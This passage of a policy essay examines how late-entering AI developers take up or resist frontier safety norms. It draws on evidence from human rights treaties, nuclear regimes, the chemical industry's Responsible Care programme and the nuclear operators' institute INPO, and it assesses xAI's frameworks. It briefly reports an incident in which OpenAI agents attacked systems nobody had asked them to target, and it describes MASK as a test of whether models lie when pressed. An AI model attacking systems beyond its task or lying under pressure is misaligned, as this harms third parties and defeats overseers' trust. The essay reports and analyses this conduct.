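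At the Vienna conference that June, both sides agreed on a text. The United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993) includes the Asian governments' phrase about particularities, but adds that states must protect all human rights regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems, and that the universality of these rights is "beyond question". The declaration recognized the Asian governments' concern and a right to development, but did not exempt them from protecting these rights.

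### When a rival does the shaming

The Bangkok governments resented foreign criticism, and there is evidence that such resentment can make conduct worse. The political scientist Rochelle Terman finds in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that the effect of public criticism depends on who makes it. A government listens to an ally because it values the relationship and cannot easily dismiss the criticism as hostile. When the critic is a rival, the government has no friendship to protect, and its citizens may admire it for standing firm.

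Allies are also reluctant to criticise one another, so most shaming comes from rivals, who are the least likely to succeed. Terman explains in Public Seminar that shaming an enemy can still be worthwhile, even if it makes the abuse worse, because it pleases voters at home and damages the enemy's reputation.

Uganda is one of her main examples. A 2009 bill proposed harsh punishments for homosexuality, including death in some versions. Western governments condemned it and some suspended aid. Many Ugandans then came to see the bill as a matter of national independence. President Yoweri Museveni had seemed to prefer a milder course, but he signed a version in 2014, which a court struck down that year on procedural grounds. *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Keen's (2025) review of the book, quotes a Ugandan journalist who believed Museveni signed because President Obama had threatened him in public.

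Defiance also occurs outside authoritarian states. Terman ran survey experiments in the United States, and Keen reports that Americans largely supported international criticism of human rights abuses, but that criticism of their own country made them less willing to campaign for human rights.

In CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*, Terman adds that shaming also fails if the target doesn't accept the norm. Keen has reservations about taking the finding too far. Public exposure helped end a famine in Sudan in the late 1980s, while governments that quietly "engaged" with Sri Lanka in 2008 and 2009 came close to complicity in its conduct of the war.

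### Making a foreign norm one's own

People can also adapt a norm rather than accept or refuse it. Acharya (2004), in *How Ideas Spread*, argues that most disputes over foreign norms end in localization, in which local people rework the norm to fit their own beliefs and institutions. He takes the idea from historians of Southeast Asia, where early rulers borrowed Hindu ideas of kingship because these added to their authority, but kept their older beliefs about a ruler's spiritual power. Thai shrines similarly placed Buddhist deities beside the local spirits.

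In the typical sequence Acharya describes, people first resist a norm because it is foreign and may threaten what they have. Then some notice that it could strengthen an existing institution and begin to argue for it in local terms. They graft it onto a norm that people already accept and prune the parts that don't fit. If this works, the older norm gains prestige from its connection with the foreign one.

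Localization is more likely if existing institutions are respected but can't handle a new problem. If people already think an institution is harmful, they may replace it altogether. Chinese reformers abandoned foot-binding around 1900 partly because they already wanted to improve the position of women. A campaign against female circumcision in Kenya in the 1930s failed because nationalists regarded the practice as part of their identity. Localization also requires advocates whom others don't regard as foreign agents, and a norm that still serves its purpose after some of its parts are removed.

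Acharya tests the idea on two proposals to ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. One was "cooperative security", adapted from a European idea that rivals become safer by talking regularly. ASEAN fitted it to its habits of informality and consensus and created the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Johnston later found Chinese diplomats changing their minds. The other, "flexible engagement", would have let members comment on one another's internal affairs. It conflicted with ASEAN's founding rule of non-interference, which most members still valued, and produced only weak measures.

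In AI, localization is hard to distinguish from dilution, since either can produce a shorter framework with unfamiliar headings. Acharya requires that pruning leave the core of the norm intact. The core of frontier safety is that a developer looks for severe dangers in its models and acts on what it finds. A company could do this with thresholds entirely different from those in OpenAI's framework, and copying the framework's headings would not ensure that it did.

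### The charge of regulatory capture

In AI, the objection is usually called regulatory capture, which means that an industry gets the state to write rules that favour it. People with quite different aims make this charge.

Some want open models to stay legal and easy to use. In July 2026 David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He was objecting to attempts to treat Chinese open-weight models as stolen property. He pointed out that two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and warned that calling such models stolen would deter others from doing the same.

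In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would classify all models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas were reasonable for true frontier companies, but he expected the threshold to cover much smaller companies over time.

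Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, fears that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want would create an oligopoly with too much influence over public policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He has invested in Anthropic and would presumably profit from its dominance, so he is a more credible critic than a competitor would be, although he also invests in other technology companies.

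Critics on the left start from the same suspicion but want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting Anthropic set the pace for the whole industry when it is winning the race and about to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is foolish to deny that regulation is needed, but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. A stricter law written by an independent regulator might satisfy both Karpf and Noah, but Sacks would strongly oppose it.

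The premise about unequal burdens is partly right. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million per model, that is 0.05% of yearly revenue for a developer with $40 billion and 5% for one with $400 million. Sacks is also right that a fixed computing threshold covers less expensive training runs as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years, when it will be far from the frontier. But legislators can correct this, for example with a revenue threshold like California's, which would spare the smaller company.

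Incumbents have no formal exemption like that of the five nuclear powers. The Californian and European rules bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as well as newcomers. But an equal rule can hurt one business model more than another. For instance, a duty to withdraw dangerous models falls hardest on open-weight developers, while the three incumbents sell mainly hosted models.

Motives are harder to judge, but one open-weights advocate has proposed a test. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) says he believes Amodei is sincere and asks him to support a law requiring companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold thinks this would slow the race, presumably because companies would invest less in models that anyone could copy. Supporting the law would be a convincing sign of good faith because it would cost Anthropic a great deal. But refusing would prove little,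 since a sincere person could also oppose the law because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

### Beijing answers Amodei

The charge was strongest when it came from China. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators the same access as employees to check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with their governments' help. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

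In the essay, Amodei also asked the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He said global pacing will require China's cooperation, yet he wanted the democracies' lead to stay as large as possible. If every developer slows down and the leader's advantage is protected, their ranking stays the same, which is what Araújo Castro had complained about.

Chinese officials responded within two days. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry took the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was milder, warning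 against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026).

Some commentators outside China share the suspicion. The technology site The Decoder had described an earlier essay by Amodei as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, asked what cooperation on safety would involve if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

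One weakness in Beijing's reply was that the Commerce Ministry treated an essay by a company executive, Amodei, as evidence of American policy. Amodei was asking for something his government had not agreed to. Trump had just played down calls for the government to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

China did not dismiss the danger either. In the week after the essay, it published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and self-improving AI, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia University, told reporters that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people assume. As at Bangkok, the dispute was mostly about who would set the terms and who would gain from them.

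Days before Amodei's essay, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The accusation fits Terman's account of shaming by a rival. It came from a government already restricting China's chip supply, and China had never accepted a norm against distillation. ABC News reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said many AI companies used the technique, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

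The ministry disputed the facts, but it also defended distillation as normal, which made it less likely to entrap itself in the way the spiral model describes. Distillation has little to do with testing models for dangerous abilities, yet the same American companies ask China to follow norms on both. If Chinese developers come to see safety testing as part of the same campaign, the accusation may have made the testing norm harder to accept.

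### The incumbents' reply

Amodei anticipated the charge of regulatory capture, writing that Anthropic had supported regulation even when people accused it of wanting to control its regulators. Incumbents can hardly be exempt from a restriction they accept first, and he committed the company to embedded evaluators without waiting for others. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that in December Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version to itself.

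Amodei also explains his growing demands as a response to growing danger. In June he wrote that transparency laws and export controls had been all that seemed possible, but that the evidence of AI's risks had since become undeniable. By September he could also point to AI's growing role in building its successors and to the incident at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

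Critics can reasonably answer that Anthropic's lead grew over the same months, so self-interest would explain the timing equally well. Amodei's own wording supports them, since he recommends coordinated pacing partly because it would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Calling on governments to impose its practices on rivals also serves a company's interests, because such rules would remove the competitive disadvantage of having adopted those practices first.

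Rivals' reactions don't settle whether the norms are self-serving. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Altman's support is what one would expect if pacing served incumbents, but Musk's xAI is a newcomer, so his support counts a little against the idea that pacing serves only them. By December, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

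Anthropic openly defends an unequal arrangement between the US and China. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China's Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that if America protects its advantage in computing, democracies will set the norms for AI, and talks with China on safety will be most likely to succeed. A leader with a comfortable margin can slow down without the fear of being overtaken that may stop two equal competitors.

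This is a serious argument, and it would require China to accept a permanent disadvantage in exchange for a promise of later cooperation. India rejected a similar offer. The export-control directive against Anthropic's models gives foreign developers another reason for caution, because it showed how quickly Washington could use an American lead to exclude other countries, whatever Anthropic wanted. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that the directive came a day after Amodei's June essay.

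Among companies in the same market, the objection is mostly about thresholds and rules on open weights, which legislators can adjust. In the case of the United States and China, the objectors are right that the proposed terms would preserve an American lead, but that doesn't show the dangers are invented.

### Telling an objector from an opportunist

A developer that sincerely objects to the norms would be expected to adopt a safety practice once it gains a say in the rules, or once a body it trusts issues them. Argentina and Brazil, for example, accepted each other's inspectors years before they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A summit deadline set by incumbents would have little effect on such a developer, and public criticism from a rival might delay adoption further. If a company starts calling a rule unfair only when the rule begins to cost it money, its objection is probably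 self-interested.

A sincere objector's framework should also change who judges the results and whose dangers count, and it should propose duties that bind incumbents too, as India did for decades with its plans for universal disarmament. An opportunist criticises the existing rules but offers no alternative, or offers one that permits whatever it was already doing.

An objector can follow a norm that it refuses to sign, so demanding work that no one observes may show the reverse of decoupling. India declared a moratorium after its 1998 nuclear tests, and Singh argued that this met the basic obligation of the test-ban treaty even though India had not joined. An AI company might likewise run demanding tests for biological risks but publish no safety framework, and a count of published frameworks would miss that work. Outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion but not a skipped safety test, so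 the company would have to show someone its results before it deserved credit for them.

If incumbents loosen their own rules, objectors will say the danger was always a pretext, and they won't need to change their own conduct. Incumbents would better test whether objectors are sincere by taking on heavier duties or offering newcomers equal terms, because a sincere objector should then accept the norms. India never had to decide whether to accept such an offer, because the countries that export nuclear technology gave it a waiver in 2008 that let it buy fuel and reactors while staying outside the NPT.

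## Whether evidence about states carries over to companies

Most newcomers in AI are companies, but most of the evidence so far is about governments. Some differences between the two make companies easier to draw into a norm, and others make it harder. Several make it easier to get a company to sign a commitment but harder to get it to do more than sign.

### How a company differs from a government

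Companies can fail or change hands. Inflection, which signed the White House commitments in July 2023, lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft the following March. By contrast, China's arms control specialists had two decades to gain influence inside a stable government. A start-up with a year's money left has good reason to drop any practice that delays its next model, so the risk of failure makes persuasion less likely to work. Failures and takeovers also make the evidence harder to interpret, because when careful companies buy careless ones, the industry can become more careful even if no one has learned anything.

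Companies are also subject to enforceable law. A regulator can fine a company and a court can make it hand over documents, which is rarely possible with a government. Threats should therefore work better on companies than on states, but a company's compliance is harder to attribute to a norm. The law also limits what a company's peers can do. The United States could cut off trade with a country building a nuclear weapon, but AI developers that jointly punish a rival, or agree to slow down together, may break antitrust law.

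Norms can spread quickly between companies because employees move between them, whereas diplomats seldom move to another country's foreign ministry. China needed years to train its own arms control specialists, while a new AI developer can hire a testing team from an incumbent in a month. But those employees can leave just as quickly, and if only five people at the company believe in the tests, a rival can hire all of them.

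Investors mostly make costly compliance less likely, since a company that depends on their money has to justify each delay to them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so one company's investors gain little from its restraint. A founder who controls most of the votes can accept lower profits out of conviction, but can also abandon a practice overnight because there is no legislature to object.

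The last difference is speed. China joined the NPT 24 years after other states began signing it, but twelve AI companies had safety frameworks within about eighteen months of the first one. That leaves little time for habits to form in the slow way Finnemore and Sikkink describe, and safety practices may change before a newcomer gets used to them.

### Responsible Care and the "velvet glove"

Other hazardous industries offer a test on real companies. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public blamed the chemical industry as a whole. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten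 principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Much like AI safety frameworks, the codes listed procedures a company should have but left each company to set its own targets and assess its own progress.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used the programme to test whether shaming, shared values and the spread of good practice could change companies' conduct without formal penalties. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

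King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Their data came from the toxic emissions reports that plants must file each year with the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical according to the smallest spill that a plant must report as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

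The firms that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, so they had a lot to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than similar firms. Once in the programme, they improved no faster than non-members. In one statistical model they improved more slowly, and in another, which compares each firm with itself over time, membership made no significant difference. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in these years, so the programme would have seemed to work if one looked only at its members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to improve non-members than members, by drawing outsiders' attention to the non-members.

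The main weakness of this comparison is that firms chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, the programme may not have caused their slow progress. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed this by using information about a firm's other plants. For example, pressure from regulators on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join, but should not directly change emissions at the owner's plant in Louisiana. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, the paper estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. An earlier version with fewer plants, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found increases of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the model. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but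 neither paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Using a different method, they estimate a reduction of only 0.66 accidents. Self-regulation may work better against accidents because an accident damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If so, AI developers that regulate themselves will do better at preventing failures that embarrass them than at preventing harm that nobody can trace to their models.

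Responsible Care also seems to have protected its members' reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one firm's accident did less damage to other chemical firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Members gained this protection without cutting pollution faster than other firms, which looks like decoupling across a whole industry.

From 2005 members had to get certificates from outside auditors, but this did not clearly help. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. A company can often pass an audit by having the right procedures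 on paper. These results should lower expectations of the auditors that American AI developers have promised to hire, unless a bad audit has consequences.

### What made the nuclear operators' institute bite

American nuclear operators had a stronger reason to watch one another. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, they feared that an accident at any plant could end the whole industry. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation.

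The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. Every two years, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. A third of the team were permanent inspectors and the rest were on loan from the industry, though never from the utility under inspection. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site, and the team watched operators handle simulated emergencies.

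Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and revealed every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. The social pressure was very strong because the audience was small and expert, and its members knew that the worst plant could ruin them all.

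Grades also affected insurance premiums, since the utilities' mutual insurer could see them and charged the best-graded sites less. The insurer required utilities to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, so a utility that left INPO risked losing its insurance.

INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and their concerns led the regulator to order a shutdown. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of the regulator as a "gorilla in the closet" when explaining why INPO did better than Responsible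 Care.

The evidence that INPO worked is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution. Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer, and the Deepwater Horizon commission reports a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents since the 1980s. But every utility was a member, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, and the regulator tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which may also explain the improvement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an official at the regulator who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

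INPO had advantages that AI companies lack. Most utilities sold electricity in separate regions at regulated prices, so they had little to fear from helping one another. They also ran similar reactors. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, credits its focus on safety "and nothing else". The chemical manufacturers' association, by contrast, began as a way to protect its members from harmful regulation.

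### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

The closest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta had joined by mid-2025. According to the Forum's *Membership*, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that its safety reviews can delay a release. It must also publish guidelines for dealing with the risks and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

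In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers ways of breaking a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This could help a newcomer that has joined the Forum and wants to test properly but does not know how. But the Forum describes the sharing as voluntary, and its published terms include no inspections or penalties.

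| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO around 2010 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on members | yearly self-assessment | inspection of every site every two years | evidence of safety processes on joining |
| Comparison with peers | informal discussion | grades shown to all chief executives | no grades |
| Cost of a poor result | mild pressure; expulsion possible but unused | explanation to peers, higher premiums, possible shutdown | none in its published terms |
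| Regulator behind it | none that enforced the codes | federal agency that could close plants | none that enforces the Forum's terms |
| Who belonged | a minority of firms, mostly large | every nuclear utility | six large developers in mid-2025 |

The Forum's entry requirements are better than Responsible Care's because they make it harder for a careless company to join just to look responsible. But they also keep out the newcomers that most need influencing. Goodman and Jinks favoured admitting badly behaved states early so that membership could influence them. Outside reviewers already grade several of the Forum's members, but a poor grade does not affect membership.

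The three incumbents want a stronger standards body. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 and that it would set standards for testing, incident reports and auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

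Their model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. Federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a government agency supervises it, so it can fine brokers or bar them from the business. No such law would require developers to belong to the planned AI body, so a developer that disliked its verdict might leave. The companies have not said how the body would enforce its standards.

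Membership is also unsettled. Li Jia reports on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that Meta and many open-model developers would probably not be assessed in the first round, but could be later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers will have little say in its standards. If they are right, a newcomer would have better grounds for making India's complaint about the NPT against the body than against existing AI laws.

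Copying INPO's inspections would also be difficult. The Deepwater Horizon commission warned that oil companies might resist a similar body for fear of antitrust claims and of revealing trade secrets to competitors. AI developers have the same two worries. An inspection team that included a rival's engineers could learn how a company trains its models, so AI inspectors would probably have to come from outside the industry.

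### How far to discount the evidence from states

Of the research on states, the work on threats and sanctions carries over best to companies. Miller's finding that sanctions can deter states before anyone imposes them should apply at least as strongly to a company within a court's jurisdiction, provided a regulator can detect violations. The main limit is that a developer may care little about the law in a market where it sells nothing.

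The evidence on empty promises also carries over well to companies. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, had much the same effect on pollution as the treaties Hathaway studied had on human rights, and outsiders could measure the industry's emissions. A newcomer's decision to publish a safety framework should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of how carefully it tests its models.

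Theories of imitation apply directly to how documents spread among companies, because DiMaggio and Powell were writing about organisations. Johnston's findings on status carry over less well. Chinese diplomats cared what an audience thought of them when it could see how they voted, and nuclear executives cared about the opinion of colleagues who knew their grades. Chemical executives also met constantly, but each company assessed its own work and could hide poor performance. Concern for status should therefore do little to improve hidden work, such as the security of model weights, until someone inspects it and compares the results.

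The evidence about persuasion carries over least well to companies, mainly because of timing. Repeated contact among specialists may change minds in a company too, but few AI companies can offer the years of stable employment that China's specialists had. A claim that an AI company has internalized a norm two years after adopting it needs evidence, such as that the practice continued after the people who introduced it left.

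Resentment of unequal rules carries over to some companies more than others. An American start-up that faces the same law as OpenAI has a weaker grievance than India had. American export controls, however, treat a Chinese developer as part of a rival state, so the experience of India and of China itself may be a better guide to its behavior than that of the chemical industry.

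## Late-entering and late-adopting companies in the United States and Europe

Companies that adopted frontier safety practices later have mostly adopted fewer of them. It is harder to establish whether the incumbents influenced them, because early and late adopters also differ in size, products and founders' prior beliefs. The records of xAI, Meta and Mistral are better evidence than averages, because the three companies faced many of the same summits and laws but responded differently.

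### Sixteen signatories of the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had complied. The average score was 53%. OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points, and Apple earned four.

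| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74% |
| Not members | 10 | 41% |

The two comparisons divide the companies in almost the same way. All six Forum members had signed in July 2023, and the only other company that signed then was Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September average, so signing early did not guarantee a good record, although Inflection had lost most of its staff by the time of the scoring.

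The scores also don't show that the Forum changed its members. Four of the six founded it, and it admits only developers that can already show a safety process. Amazon and Meta joined seven months before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, which is little time for peers to change how a large company works. Members also had a small built-in advantage, because one of the 30 points went to companies that share information about risks through a forum, and most of the companies that earned that point did so through this one.

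Much of the remaining difference comes from the companies' lines of business. Palantir and Scale AI do not compete to build frontier models, so promising to guard unreleased model weights commits them to little. Large companies can also afford staff to write policies and reports, but size cannot be the whole explanation because Apple came last. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' existing practices were closer to the commitments. If so, the early signatories scored well without learning anything from one another. To detect socialization, researchers would have to score companies before and after they joined and compare them with similar companies that stayed out, as King and Lenox did with chemical plants.

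The details also weaken one apparent sign of decoupling, the contrast between visible and hidden work, which is probably real but smaller than it looks from the scores. The average score was 92% for watermarking, which is visible, while 11 of the 16 companies scored zero for the security of model weights, which is hidden. But half of the companies make no audio or image models, so they automatically got full marks for watermarking, and a company with strong security may have good reasons not to describe it.

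### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

xAI and Mistral never signed the White House commitments, so neither is among the 16. xAI does appear in a review of the twelve published safety frameworks by SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, drew up 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, measures them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them.

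Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because the practice began in 2023 and is being compared with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. The peer ceiling, as Stelling and colleagues call it, is more useful for the question of imitation. It is the score a company would get by copying the best of the twelve on every criterion, and it comes to 54%. Since Anthropic scored only 34%, other companies must do better than it on many criteria.

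OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably account for some of those points, but companies outside the original three also do well on some criteria. Anthropic scored 75% on whether a named executive is responsible for risk, followed by G42, Cohere and Microsoft with 25% each, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cohere had the lowest total score of all, so even a newcomer with a weaker framework overall can do better than incumbents on a particular criterion.

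The gap between best and typical practice is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, even though governance should be easy to imitate. Appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no advance in AI, and banks have done it for years. The scores are consistent with two explanations. Newcomers may be copying the incumbents' gaps along with their practices, or executives may be reluctant to create posts whose holders could challenge them.

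### The summer 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade what companies do as well as what they promise in their frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and published the results in July. It used 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The table leaves out the three Chinese companies, which scored between 0.47 and 0.88.

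| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The ranking is consistent with later arrivals adopting less, but the index is partly circular as evidence for this because companies gain credit for signing the Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice and for answering the institute's own questionnaire. The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. Perhaps responsible companies are more willing to answer, but answering also directly helps a company's grade and lets it submit evidence that nobody else has.

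The grading also puts companies that reject the norms at a disadvantage. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The panel includes Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have warned publicly about extreme risks from AI. They may well be right, but a company that thinks such risks are exaggerated will get a poor grade from them no matter how carefully it tests for the dangers it does believe in.

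Small differences in grade mean little. The institute lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table but a C+ in its text, and xAI's 0.65 is just below a D-. Two indicators on harm and military use were also new in this edition, so part of xAI's fall may reflect a change in the test.

The institute could not judge how well companies guard their model weights because they disclose so little. Other work is not public because the law keeps it between companies and officials. For example, large developers must regularly send risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A company could therefore be doing more than its grade reflects.

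### xAI and the legal calendar

xAI signed at Seoul in May 2024 and had a framework on METR's list by the following March. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card. It told the public that it had tested the model but gave no details, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. She noted the contrast with Elon Musk's long record of warnings about AI. Musk did not need the incumbents to persuade him that AI was dangerous, yet his belief did not produce the most basic public document on time.

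After that, xAI published safety documents more regularly. It issued a revised framework, xAI (2025), on 20 August 2025. It had also published a model card for Grok 4 by 17 November, the date of xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) followed in April and covered weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

xAI's next two frameworks appeared just before legal deadlines. xAI dated the first 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and said in it that the framework complied with that law. The second took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the EU could begin to fine developers. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which it cites repeatedly in the June framework.

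Legal pressure made xAI stricter in one respect. In August 2025, the company defined a catastrophic event as one that causes more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. In December, it added California's lower threshold.

The law's effect on xAI's thresholds was less welcome. In the December framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
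- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it knows when someone presses it to lie.

The second condition was very lax, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. But an outsider with access to the tests could have checked both conditions, and most of xAI's competitors offered few numbers of this kind. In the June framework, xAI (2026) replaced both conditions with a promise to continue developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. METR had found that xAI's earlier text had no condition for halting development. The new promise adds one, but xAI does not say what level of risk it would find unacceptable.

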